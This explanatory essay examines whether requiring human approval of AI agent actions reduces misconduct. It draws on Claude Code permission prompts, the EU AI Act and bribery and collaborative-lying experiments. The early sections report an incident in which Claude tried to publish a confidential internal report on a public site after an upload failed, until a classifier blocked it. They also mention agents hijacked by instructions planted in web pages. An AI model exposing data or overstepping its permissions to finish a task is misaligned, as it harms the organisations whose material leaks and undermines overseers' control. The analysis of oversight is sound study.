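# Does requiring human approval of AI agent actions reduce or increase misconduct?

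## What an approval step is and why it is expected to prevent misconduct

Claude Code is an AI agent for programmers, meaning an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands and changing files, as well as producing text. Its maker, Anthropic, offers a Manual mode in which the agent waits for the user's approval before most such actions. If the agent is about to run a program's tests, for example, a box appears with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and turn off further questions about it, approve it and leave later checks to an automatic reviewer, or refuse.

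A message like this is a permission prompt. Companies build these prompts into agents because they assume misconduct becomes rarer when a second party has to agree. The assumption is older than AI agents, and anti-corruption rules and computer security standards both rely on it. It is not clear that the assumption is correct. In some experiments, a second decision-maker made bribery or lying more common, and in a recent test, most people who had to approve a coding agent's commands let a dangerous one through.

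### The parties and the rules

An approval step is a point where an action put forward by one party (the proposer) cannot go ahead until another party (the approver) agrees to it. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, Claude Code is the proposer and the programmer is the approver. The agent cannot skip this step because the program around the language model enforces it. Anthropic explains that instructions to the model can change what it attempts but not what the program allows.

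Not every action needs approval, though. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder, usually run without a prompt. If a user chooses "don't ask again" for a command, that choice also applies to later sessions in the same project. The approver also judges a command by its text, which may not show what the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's files list under that name. Human approval is also no longer the norm in this product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its plans have started since August 2026 in a mode where actions are reviewed by a classifier, a program that sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

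In another design, from the software company LangChain, the approver may approve, edit or reject each action. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it in a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They consider it impossible for people to approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, so somebody has to choose where the agent must stop for approval. Singapore's government framework for agents lists four such points: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user.

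"Human in the loop" is a wider term than "approval step" and covers any design in which a person must confirm, or can stop, what an automated system does. A supervisor who watches an agent and can stop it is in the loop, even if the agent never needs the supervisor's consent to act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the term to several fields that gave the person different jobs. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's responses become training data. A user who answers permission prompts may be doing all three while also trying to do their own work.

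The four-eyes principle requires at least two people to consent to a transaction. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, counts it among the most prominent measures in anti-corruption advice from bodies such as Transparency International and the OECD, but observes that it had neither a theoretical analysis nor traceable evidence behind it when he wrote. Computer security has its own version, dual authorization, in which certain commands execute only after two authorised people have approved them. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute, lists it as a way to reduce the risk from insiders.

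### Where the misconduct comes from

Misconduct is breaking a rule or harming others for gain or to reach a goal, as when an agent knowingly exceeds a spending limit to finish its task. An honest error, such as calling a tool with the wrong settings (one of the faults that Mitchell and colleagues list), can do as much damage but has no such motive.

To stop an error, an approver needs only enough knowledge and attention to notice it, because nobody wants the error to go through. Misconduct benefits someone, so the approver must also be willing to refuse.

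Some cases are borderline. Anthropic reports that after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, its model Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. An observer cannot easily tell whether Claude overlooked the report's confidentiality or disregarded it. Either way, the action counts as misconduct under the definition because it would have exposed internal material in order to complete a task.

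The intent behind an agent's planned misconduct can come from different sources, and an approval step serves a different purpose for each.

The user may want the agent to cheat. For example, a contractor might tell an agent to alter failed test results before a client sees them. If the agent then requests permission, the contractor is only confirming their own instruction, so the approval step adds no second person. In a related point, Mitchell and colleagues write that agents that ask users for approval blur the line between user and overseer.

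The agent may instead misbehave without being asked, as Claude did with the failed upload. Permission prompts suit this case best because the user didn't request the action and usually has reason to stop it. The same is true when an outsider hijacks the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page it reads. When Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it distinguished this kind of harm from harm that users had ordered. It rated the severity of the harm on one scale and how explicitly the user had asked for the action on another.

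The approver may also gain from an act that the agent proposed. An agent preparing a quarterly report might suggest booking next quarter's sales early, and the manager who approves the report might have a bonus that depends on this quarter's sales. The manager did not ask for the manipulation and may well have noticed it, but has a reason to approve it.

### The argument for a second person

In a guideline on separating duties among state employees, the Missouri Office of Administration gives the usual reasoning that malicious collusion between two or more authorised people is "much less likely than one person engaging alone in inappropriate behavior."

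A short calculation shows where this comes from. Let p be the probability that an official, deciding alone, would consent to a corrupt act. If two officials must both consent, and each decides independently of the other, the act passes with probability

p × p = p²

If misconduct requires two people to go along with it, and each would do so independently with probability 0.3, the chance of misconduct falls from 0.3 with one person to 0.09 with two. Schikora makes the same argument for two officials who may differ in their readiness to take a bribe. The product of two probabilities cannot exceed either one, so adding a second independent official lowers corruption or, at worst, leaves it unchanged.

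Everything hangs on the word "independently". Two officials from the same office share a boss, a culture and a view of what everyone else does, so a situation that tempts one of them will tend to tempt the other. If r stands for the correlation between their choices, the chance that both consent becomes

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If the two officials' decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both say yes is 0.195, about double the figure for independent decisions. If the correlation is perfect, the second official says yes exactly when the first does, so the chance is 0.3, the same as with one official.

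Correlation alone cannot push the chance above 0.3, because each official still consents only 30% of the time. Persuasion can, because it changes how often a person consents. Suppose the two officials start with independent inclinations and then talk. Both are willing from the outset in 9% of cases, neither is in 49%, and in the remaining 42% one is willing and the other is not. If the willing official wins the other over with probability q, the act passes with probability

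p² + 2p(1 − p) × q

or 0.09 + 0.42q in this example. At q = 0.5 the result is 0.3, the same as for one official alone. At q = 0.75 it is 0.405. The tipping point of one half does not depend on p, so under these assumptions a second official raises corruption whenever the willing party wins more than half of the disagreements. Giving the reluctant official a veto does not rule this out, since someone who has changed their mind will not use it. Schikora found something of this kind in a laboratory bribery game, where corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 47% of the time with two who faced the same incentives.

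An agent and its user are seldom as alike as two officials, so for them it helps to keep the two sides apart. Say the agent proposes a harmful action in a share a of its sessions, and the user blocks a share c of those proposals. This second number is the catch rate. Harm then goes ahead in

a × (1 − c)

of sessions. As long as a stays the same, any catch rate above zero reduces harm. But a may not stay the same. A user who expects to see a prompt later might give looser instructions, and a company might give the agent wider powers for the same reason. With a catch rate as low as the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among paid testers, a rise of about 16% in harmful proposals would use up the whole benefit.

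The argument for a second person can therefore fail in three ways:

- Complicity: the approver understands the action and consents anyway, because of a share in the gain or because the proposer has been persuasive.
- Diffused responsibility: each party feels less answerable for the outcome because the other one also decided, and so both become readier to go along.
- Inattention: the approver says yes without examining the action, a habit that grows with the number of requests and that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue.

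In a log, all of these can appear as a harmful action with a "yes" beside it, but they need different remedies. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the people who perform dual authorization to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation makes it harder for two people to form a corrupt agreement, but it does little about an approver who does not read the requests. Showing that approver fewer prompts might help, though it would make no difference to one who has taken a bribe.

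### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, reflects a similar expectation. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include certain systems for border control and law enforcement. Most AI systems, normally including ordinary coding assistants, fall outside this category. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act.

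The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. This last requirement addresses a form of inattention, but Article 14 has no matching provision for an overseer who stands to gain from a harmful output.

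Most of these duties involve a human without creating an approval step, since a person who can override a system need not consent before it acts. Article 14(5) does create an approval step for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where it considers this requirement disproportionate.

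None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that this date worried businesses because there were not enough standards and technical guidelines. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, then postponed the duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

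The two-person rule guards against error more than against misconduct. Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned. The recital also allows both confirming persons to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Article 14(5) requires them to verify the match separately but does not otherwise require them to be independent of each other. Two colleagues who look at the same blurred photograph and the same suggested match may well make the same mistake, in which case the chance that both confirm a wrong match is closer to p, the chance that one person does, than to p².

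## Two officials who must both agree to take a bribe

Schikora's bribery game directly tests the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a decision. Participants at the University of Munich played it for real money, and adding a second official nearly doubled the rate of corrupt deals.

### The game and its payoffs

The game has a briber, an official and a "public" that bears the harm. In each round, the briber and the official each start with 12 units, worth five euro cents apiece. A round has up to three stages.

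1. The briber offers the official between 0 and 12 units. The experimenter triples the offer, on the reasoning that money is worth more to a poor official than to a wealthy client.
2. The official accepts or rejects. An official who accepts keeps the tripled amount. An official who rejects keeps only the original amount, the rest goes to the public, and the round ends.
3. An official who accepted decides whether to deliver the favour. Delivering it costs the official 4 units, gains the briber 16 and costs the public 24. If the official keeps the bribe and does nothing, the briber gets no favour and the public loses 4.

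Suppose the briber offers 5 units. If the official accepts and delivers, the briber ends the round with 12 − 5 + 16 = 23 units and the official with 12 + 15 − 4 = 23. If the official accepts but then does nothing, the official ends with 27 and the briber with 7. A completed deal leaves the briber, the official and the public with 12 fewer units in total than a rejected one, whatever the size of the bribe.

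The harm was real, reducing the earnings of four other participants in six of the eight sessions and a donation to Doctors Without Borders in the other two. Behaviour did not differ noticeably between these two arrangements. The instructions never mentioned bribery and referred only to a "transfer" that the recipient could "keep" or "distribute".

The briber cannot enforce the deal. In the last round, a purely selfish official would take the money and do nothing. A briber who expected this would offer nothing in that round, so the official would have no reason to deliver in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Corruption survives only if officials give up 4 units to deliver now, in the hope of further bribes, and bribers trust them to do so.

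### How two officials decide together

When the game has two officials, they follow the same procedure at stages 2 and 3. Each first chooses separately. If they disagree, each sees the other's choice and both choose again. If they still disagree, they can exchange typed messages for one minute before making a final choice. If the final choices also differ, the bribe is rejected at stage 2 or the favour is not delivered at stage 3, so either official can veto the deal by refusing all three times.

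Adding a second official means that two people decide and that the bribe may have to satisfy both of them. To separate these effects, Schikora ran four versions of the game with 48 participants each. Everyone played ten rounds with the same partners.

| Version | Separate groups | Each official's income from an accepted bribe b | Corrupt deals that succeeded | Average bribe (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
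| One briber, one official | 24 | 3b | 25% | 3.18 |
| Two bribers, two officials who decide alone | 12 | 3b | 25% | 3.16 |
| One briber, two officials who decide together | 16 | 3b | 47% | 3.58 |
| Two bribers, two officials who decide together | 12 | 1.5b | 42% | 4.15 |

In the third version, both officials receive the full tripled bribe, although the briber pays only once. Each stands to gain as much as a lone official in the first version, so the rise from 25% to 47% comes from deciding together. If deciding together made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time (p = 0.034).

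In the fourth version, the officials split both the bribe and the cost of delivering the favour. The success rate was 5 points lower than with a full bribe each, which is weak evidence that splitting deters corruption (p = 0.082). Bribers also offered more in this version. Many offered 10 units, which gave each official as much as an unsplit bribe of 5. The larger offers probably hid some of the deterrent effect. Even so, the success rate was well above the 25% for officials who decided alone.

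The public was harmed more when officials decided together. The average harm per participant was €5.13 and €5.38 in the two versions with joint decisions, compared with €2.90 and €3.49 in the two where officials decided alone.

### Why 6% is only an illustration

If two officials each agreed to a bribe 25% of the time, independently of each other, both would agree in about 6% of cases. The observed rate was 47%, more than seven times as high. The comparison shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail, but the 6% figure isn't a forecast of what independent officials would have done in this game.

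One reason is that both officials respond to the same offer. In Schikora's statistical model, a lone official completes the deal about 15% of the time for a bribe of 2 units and 72% of the time for a bribe of 10. Suppose half of all offers were 2 and half were 10. A lone official would complete the deal 43% of the time on average, and squaring that gives 19%. But two independent officials would both consent to 2% of the small bribes and 51% of the large ones, or 27% overall.

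Bribers also adjust to the officials they face, so if officials had really refused 94% of the time, some bribers would have raised their offers and others would have stopped making them. For an organisation considering a second signature, the relevant comparison is the 25% found with one official.

### Persuasion between the officials

Schikora explains the increase with persuasive argument theory, from social psychology. Under this theory, the member with the best argument for what the group wants tends to prevail in a discussion. Both officials wanted money, and the best way to earn it over ten rounds was to keep the briber paying.

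The officials' first choices support this. When each was offered a full bribe, they initially disagreed in 51 of 160 possible deals, and 37 of those disagreements (73%) ended in a completed deal. When the bribe was split, they disagreed in 93 of 240, and 49 (53%) ended in a completed deal. Both percentages are above one half, the threshold in the simple model of persuasion. If every initial disagreement had ended in a refusal, the success rates would have been 24% with full bribes and 22% with split bribes, about the same as with a lone official.

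Persuasion within a round explains only part of why pairs accepted the deal more often than lone officials. In the same counts, the first choice of each official in a pair, made before their partner had tried to change their mind in that round, favoured the deal about 40% of the time in both versions, against a 25% success rate for lone officials. Resolving disagreements then raised the rate to 47% when each official got a full bribe, but by only about one point when they split one.

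Earlier conversations with the same partner could explain some of this readiness, but they cannot easily explain all of it, because the pairs were highly corrupt from the start. *Four Essays on Corruption and Cooperation* (Schikora, 2010), a dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, plots the success rate in each round. The pairs' rate started very high, declined gradually and fell sharply at the end, while the lone officials' rate was lower and fairly steady. The paired officials may have felt less responsible because they shared the decision, but the experiment did not measure this.

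The sharp fall in the last round does suggest calculation, since there are no future bribes left to protect. So does pairs' response to the size of an offer. In the statistical model, pairs in which each official gets a full bribe complete 17% of deals when the bribe is 3 units, slightly fewer than the 20% for a lone official. When the bribe is 8 units, they complete 72%, compared with 56% for a lone official. Pairs punished stingy bribers and rewarded generous ones more consistently than individuals did, which gave bribers a reason to pay more.

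### What the officials wrote to each other

Of the 28 pairs, 22 used the chat at least once. Schikora sorted their 132 statements by the kind of argument they contained:

- 52 argued for delivering the favour so that the bribes would continue.
- 11 argued for refusing this time in order to extract a larger bribe next time.
- 5 argued against the deal because it harmed other people.
- 11 mixed concern for others with an argument for profit.
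- 53 contained no argument, such as greetings.

Of the 52 statements in favour of delivering, 36 came from chats that ended in a completed deal. One participant wrote, "Let us cooperate, otherwise we won't get any profit". Moral arguments were rare, and when one came up, a profit argument followed in the same chat more than three quarters of the time.

Schikora also concludes that the moral arguments did not work, because most of the statements containing one came before a completed deal. That conclusion depends on the mixed statements, nine of which came before a completed deal. Four of the five purely moral statements came before a refusal. These five statements don't support Schikora's conclusion, though they are too few to show that moral arguments work.

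It is also unclear how much the arguments themselves mattered. The officials chose what to write, so the pairs that discussed profits may already have been close to a deal. Some officials may have changed their minds at the second choice, before the chat opened, when they knew only that their partner disagreed. Schikora leaves it to later research to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the rest of the procedure.

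The analysis of disagreements focuses on stage 3, where both officials have already agreed to keep the bribe. An official who votes no at that point spares the public 20 units of harm, but also saves money by cheating the briber. Some of those who gave way may have wanted to spare the public, while others may have wanted the 4 units. The 73% is therefore not the share of honest officials whom a corrupt colleague persuaded.

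### How far the result carries

The study has fewer independent observations than its 192 participants and ten rounds suggest, because people in the same group influence each other throughout. The main comparison is between 24 groups with one official and 16 with two. The other compares 16 groups with the full bribe to 12 with the split bribe. The study is a working paper from a single laboratory. Its game has no chance of detection, and instead uses a cost of 4 units to represent both the risk of punishment and the practical trouble of hiding a crime.

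In the joint-decision version where each official receives a full bribe, the two together receive twice what the briber pays, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. Splitting the bribe removes this problem, but in that version each pair deals with both bribers in every round, whereas officials who decide alone in groups of four meet a given briber only every second round. More frequent contact might increase corruption. However, among officials who decided alone, those who met the same briber in all ten rounds had the same 25% success rate as those who met each briber only five times, so a large effect seems unlikely.

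The experiment's most important limit is that every approver earned money from the bribe. It is evidence about complicity when a briber can pay everyone whose consent is needed, but it does not test a second official on a fixed salary who gains nothing from the deal and may lose their job over it. It also provides little evidence about inattention, because the procedure showed the officials each disagreement and made them choose again.

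### Later bribery experiments

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether offering or receiving bribes. The data file, which Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) published as *Converted data*, covers 504 students from Kassel and Nankai who took part in 2009 and 2010. Each group had three members who could talk and had to settle on one decision, so the experiment tests group decisions in general rather than a two-person veto specifically.

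Unlike the other participants, German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. In Germany, all-female groups were the most honest and all-male groups the most corrupt. In China, mixed groups were more corrupt than all-male or all-female groups. Deciding together evidently does not affect everyone the same way, but the patterns differed between the two countries, so it is hard to derive a general rule about who should sit on an approval panel.

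Other experiments found that a second person reduced bribery, at least sometimes. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side, so two people had to agree to pay a bribe. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The two bribers could not talk to each other. Their choice also differed from that of Munich's officials, because a briber has to pay before knowing whether the official will return the favour.

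Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that corruption fell significantly when they introduced the principle into deals initiated by the briber. They attribute this to the briber's uncertainty about the lowest bribe an official would accept. The briber has to guess, and a second official makes it harder to guess right.

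The benefit disappeared when Fan and colleagues added an intermediary who knew the official's minimum price. This suggests that a second signature deters bribery partly by making the deal hard to arrange, and that this effect depends on bribers not knowing what the officials will accept. In Munich, the bribers dealt with the same officials for ten rounds, so they had plenty of time to learn which offers worked. This may help explain why the two experiments disagree, although they differ in other ways too.

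### Whether the officials can talk

Communication may also explain the mixed results. The officials in Munich and the groups in China and Germany could talk, while the paired bribers in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's experiment could not. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) tested this by letting some pairs of officials chat for 30 seconds before each decided whether to accept a bribe. It is a student seminar paper, and its 177 participants received snacks instead of the money they won in the game, so its numbers deserve less weight than those of the other experiments. They are still useful because the test isolates the effect of the chat.

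Without the chat, individual officials accepted 50% of the bribes offered to them, and both accepted 25% of the time, as expected if they decided independently. With the chat, individual acceptance rose only to 52%, but both accepted 41% of the time. The chat led them to make the same decision more often, 79% of the time instead of 50%, and joint refusals also became more common. Most messages were short attempts to find out what the other official planned to do.

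This differs from Munich, where the willing official tended to get their way. Here the chat mainly made the two officials' decisions more correlated, which alone cannot make two officials more corrupt than one. If a lone official would have accepted about half of the bribes, the pairs who talked were still somewhat less corrupt, at 41%. Horten had no version with one official, so that comparison is a guess.

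The incentives may explain the difference. In Horten's game, an official who accepted got the bribe if the partner also accepted and lost nothing if the partner refused, and the players changed partners every round. The officials had no long relationship with a briber to manage and no later bribes to plan for, so they had less to persuade each other about.

The effect on total harm is also less certain than stated in the abstract. Firms offered bribes less often when the officials could talk (54% of the time) than when they could not (67%). Both officials accepted a bribe in 33 of 150 possible deals (22%) with the chat and 24 of 145 (17%) without it. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance in samples this small.

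A larger experiment suggests that talking and deciding jointly are not enough to make people more selfish. In *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) let students and finance professionals take any share of the money belonging to 16 other people. The preregistered study had more than 860 participants. They decided once alone and once in a pair that could chat and had to agree on a share. Among both students and professionals, pairs took about as much as individuals.

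The game involved no bribery, so the pairs had no briber to keep happy and no future income to protect. That fits the view that the Munich pairs became more corrupt because they were better at managing a profitable relationship. But students acting alone already took 69% of the victims' money on average, and professionals 64%, which left pairs less room to take more. Pairs also had to agree on a number, and a disagreement did not count as a refusal, so an honest partner had no simple veto.

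### A joint act with the same outcome

In *Easier Together*, Verbel (2024) tested whether people are more willing to act corruptly when someone else has to act too. Three people each began with 100 units. In the bribery game, a citizen could offer a bribe, and if the official accepted it, they each ended with 120 units and the third person with 60. In a matching embezzlement game, the official could produce the same result alone. Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to take part in bribery than to embezzle.

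Verbel attributes the difference to shared responsibility. Once the citizen had offered a bribe, the official's choice still decided the outcome, so a belief that the choice didn't matter cannot explain the difference. Reciprocity might explain it, because the citizen in the bribery game has asked for the deal, while the citizen in the embezzlement game only benefits from the official's act. The experiment does not separate reciprocity from shared responsibility.

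Officials' greater willingness may not increase corruption, because bribery also needs a citizen to offer the bribe. Suppose 40% of officials would embezzle alone and 49% would accept a bribe. Bribery would then be more common than embezzlement only if citizens offered a bribe more than 82% of the time. At any lower rate, requiring a second person would still reduce corruption, even though it made each official more willing to take part.

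## Pairs who are paid only if their reports match

Both officials in Schikora's game profited from the bribe. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) varied who profited. They used a die-roll task, in which people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting higher numbers. Researchers can't prove that any single report is false, but they can detect lying from the group's average.

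### The task and the honest baseline

Player A rolls a die and types in the result. Player B sees A's report, rolls another die and types in a result. If the two numbers match, each player earns that number in euros, so a pair of 4s brings €4 each. If they differ, both earn nothing. A then sees B's report and the next round begins. Twenty pairs of German students played 20 rounds, and the experimenters paid them for one round picked at random.

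Whatever A reports, an honest B has a one-in-six chance of rolling the same number. Honest pairs would therefore match in 20 × 1/6 = 3.3 rounds on average, and their reports would average 3.5. The real pairs matched in 16.3 rounds, or 81.5% of the time. A's reports averaged 5.02, so the A players were inflating their rolls while the B players were inventing matches. (The abstract puts the share of matches at 489% above the honest level. In fact 16.3 is 4.89 times 3.33, which makes it 389% higher.)

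The match rate gives a rough idea of how often B lied. Suppose B never hides a real match and turns a share s of non-matching rolls into false matches. The match rate is then

1/6 + 5/6 × s

and a rate of 81.5% implies that s is about 0.78. Ten of the 20 B players reported a match in every round, which an honest player would do less than once in three quadrillion attempts.

Another 36 students did the task alone, rolling and reporting twice in each round and earning the number they reported if both reports matched. They reported 11.0 matches on average, and pairs reported 48% more. Some of the extra lying in pairs may have been a favour to the partner, because a match earned money for both people in a pair but for only one person working alone.

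### What happened when only one partner gained

In the main version, the players had aligned payoffs, meaning both gained equally from a dishonest act. Weisel and Shalvi then changed B's pay but not A's. The last column of the table gives the result of the formula above for each version.

| Version | What B earns | Matches in 20 rounds | Estimated share of non-matching rolls turned into a match |
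|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned payoffs | The reported number, for a match | 16.3 | 78% |
| High reward | €6 for any match | 15.3 | 72% |
| Low reward | €1 for any match | 12.2 | 53% |
| One person alone | The reported number, for a match | 11.0 | 46% |
| Fixed pay | €1 in every round, match or not | 8.3 | 30% |
| Honest reporting | – | 3.3 | 0% |

With fixed pay, B earned the same whether or not the reports matched. These pairs reported about half as many matches as pairs with aligned payoffs, and fewer than people working alone. The comparison with people working alone is fairer here because a match benefits only one person in both cases. It suggests that adding a second person reduces cheating when that person has no stake in it, although 20 pairs and 36 individuals are too few to be sure. B players on fixed pay still falsely reported a match about 30% of the time when they had the chance,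 even though only A profited.

Fixed pay also reduced payouts to a pair from €8.56 a round to €2.80, even though an honest B earns a guaranteed €1 instead of the €0.58 that honest play would bring under aligned payoffs. Weisel and Shalvi point out that an employer could screen applicants by offering a fixed wage, because only someone who plans to cheat has a reason to turn it down.

Changing A's pay in the same ways had nearly the same effect on the number of matches, which surprised the researchers because only B can create a match. When A earned a fixed €1, B's reward for matching a given number stayed the same, yet B players lied less. They may have found it harder to excuse a lie that helped nobody else. Or A players, with nothing to gain, may have reported lower numbers, which made a match worth less to B. Either way, an organisation that cannot remove the approver's stake might get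 a similar benefit from removing the proposer's.

The players communicated only through their reports, but that was enough to coordinate. Five A players reported a 6 in all 20 rounds, and their partners matched every one. In the other 15 pairs, only five B players matched every time. In one pair, both players had reported 4s for five rounds when B answered another 4 with a 6. The mismatch cost them both €4 for that round and looks like a suggestion to report higher numbers.

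### Repeating the experiment

Weisel and Shalvi ran the aligned and fixed-pay versions again with students in Nottingham and found similar levels of lying. Doubling the stakes made no difference. Paying everyone an extra £2 per round, whatever they reported, seemed to reduce lying under aligned payoffs, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.08).

An independent, direct replication by Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017), *The collaborative roots of corruption?*, gave less clear evidence and stressed how much context matters when measuring dishonesty in pairs. FORRT's *The collaborative roots of corruption*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed" based only on the abstract, while other researchers have counted the replication as a success. The finding that pairs lie a great deal in this task does not depend on this replication, since Leib, Köbis and colleagues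 (2021), in their meta-analysis *Collaborative Dishonesty*, count ten papers that used the task with nearly 4,000 participants. It is less certain how much more pairs lie than individuals.

### How far B resembles an approver

B has a veto, like an approver, because the pair is paid only if B's report matches A's. But B never sees A's die and so cannot check whether A told the truth. B can block a false report only by honestly reporting B's own roll. This also blocks five out of six true reports, because the two rolls are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary approver, B usually has to lie to approve even an honest report.

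The task therefore measures complicity but not checking. It may understate complicity in real approvals, because B has to invent a number, while a manager who signs a false expense claim can pretend not to have noticed.

### A checker who can take a cut

Thielmann, Böhm and Hilbig (2021), in *Buying Unethical Loyalty*, gave the second player something to verify. Their "unethical loyalty game" has four steps:

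1. The claimant rolls a die inside a cup, looks at it and covers the cup with a lid.
2. A computer shows the claimant a randomly chosen target number and asks whether the roll hit it. A "yes" is worth between €10 and €15, and a "no" is worth nothing.
3. A claimant who answers "yes" can offer the checker any part of the money.
4. The checker lifts the lid, sees the die, and then learns the target, the claimant's answer and the offer. If the checker confirms a "yes", both receive their shares. If the checker calls it false, neither gets anything.

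The students played in 144 pairs. They did not meet their partners during the game and could not punish them afterwards. The instructions avoided words such as "bribe". An experimenter later recorded what each die showed, so the researchers knew which claims were false.

Of the 124 claimants who missed their target, 106 said they had hit it. Checkers confirmed 91 of those false claims (86%), a catch rate of 14%. That is close to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among paid testers of its coding agent, but these checkers had just walked over to a table to look at one die, so inattention can explain few of their false confirmations.

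Checkers also confirmed 17 of the 20 true claims (85%). Their approval therefore gave almost no information about whether a claim was true. False claims made up 84.1% of the "yes" claims before the check and 84.3% of those that passed it.

Some of the rejections may have been mistakes or careless answers. Two of the 18 checkers who saw a true "no" called it false, although no money depended on their answer. If the other checkers made such errors at a similar rate, the number who deliberately stopped a lie could be well below 15.

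Claimants seem to have understood that they had to offer more to get a false claim confirmed. Liars offered the checker 43% of the money on average, compared with 28% from truthful claimants, and checkers were more likely to confirm a lie when the offer was larger. Because liars paid more, the equal approval rates for true and false claims do not mean that checkers were indifferent to the truth. Truthful claimants had to pay too, because a checker could call a true claim false without penalty.

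Participants had filled in a personality questionnaire that includes a scale called Honesty–Humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. After a missed roll, pairs in which both people had low scores collected money through a joint lie 88% of the time, compared with 63% for pairs in which both had high scores. Choosing more honest people for both roles would have helped, but most of the false claims would still have been paid.

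The experiment had no version without a checker, so it can't show whether adding one increases or reduces misconduct. Of the 124 people who missed their target, 91 (73%) were able to turn a false claim into money. The checking step made things worse only if fewer than 73% would have lied with nobody checking. The experiment also did not reward checkers for being right. Thielmann and colleagues suggest paying a bonus for correctly exposing a lie, which they expect would make checkers less willing to cover one up.

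### A second person who sees the true roll

In the matching task, an honest B usually leaves an honest A unpaid. *Similarity increases collaborative cheating* (Irlenbusch, Mussweiler and colleagues, 2020) used a "die-in-the-box" task that avoids this problem. A rolls a die and reports a number. B sees the same die and has to report what it shows. If the reports agree, both players earn according to that number, and if they differ, both earn according to the lower one.

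Suppose the die shows 2 and A reports 5. If B also reports 5, they both earn the amount for a 5. If B reports 2, they both earn the amount for a 2, so they lose only money they weren't entitled to. If A reports honestly, an honest B will always confirm the report. This task is the closest in this section to an ordinary approval step, except that B shares the gain from a false claim. The cheating also hurts people outside the pair.

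Irlenbusch and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,080 people in total to test whether feeling similar to someone changes how much people cheat. Feeling similar tended to increase cheating when the setting drew attention to the collaborator, and to reduce it when the setting drew attention to the people it harmed. A company code of conduct that stressed what employees have in common led to more cheating than one that stressed what they share with the rest of society.

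This affects who should approve whose work. An approver from the proposer's own team knows the work better, but may feel closer to the proposer than to whoever is harmed. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches allows both people to come from the same organisation, so it doesn't remove that risk.

### Honest people who keep a lying partner

In *Ethical Free Riding*, Gross, Leib and colleagues (2018) studied people who tell the truth themselves but prefer a partner who lies. They define ethical free riding as intentionally benefiting from others' rule-breaking without breaking any rules oneself.

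The researchers changed the matching task in three ways. The die appeared on each player's computer screen, so every lie could be identified later. Money earned through false matches came out of a planned donation to charity. Each player received €3 a round regardless of the reports, plus half the reported number in euros if the reports matched. In the main version, with 160 participants in Amsterdam, players could ask for a new partner after every three rounds. If either player asked, the pair normally split up.

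Players who lied looked for partners who also lied. Both players lied in half of the pairs, and members of these pairs asked for a new partner only 3.5% of the time. More surprisingly, A players who had reported all three of their rolls truthfully asked for a new partner 46% of the time if B had matched none of their reports, but only 11% of the time if B had matched all three.

Money is a better explanation for why these A players stayed than the idea that they gave their partners the benefit of the doubt. Over three rounds, an honest A could expect to earn €0.87 on top of the fixed pay with an honest B, and €5.25 with a B who always matched. An honest B matches three reports in a row less than 0.5% of the time. If doubt had kept honest players from leaving, they should have left more often as the run of matches grew less believable, but they left less often.

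About 29% of participants counted as honest, based on their most common behaviour. Nearly two thirds of these were ethical free riders, who tended to stay with liars and leave honest partners. The rest did the opposite.

Someone who approves an agent's work could be in a similar position. A sales manager might file only accurate reports and still avoid asking how a subordinate, or an AI agent, keeps reaching targets. No permission prompt would record the manager agreeing to anything improper. This differs from complicity in the earlier experiments because the honest partner never has to approve a lie.

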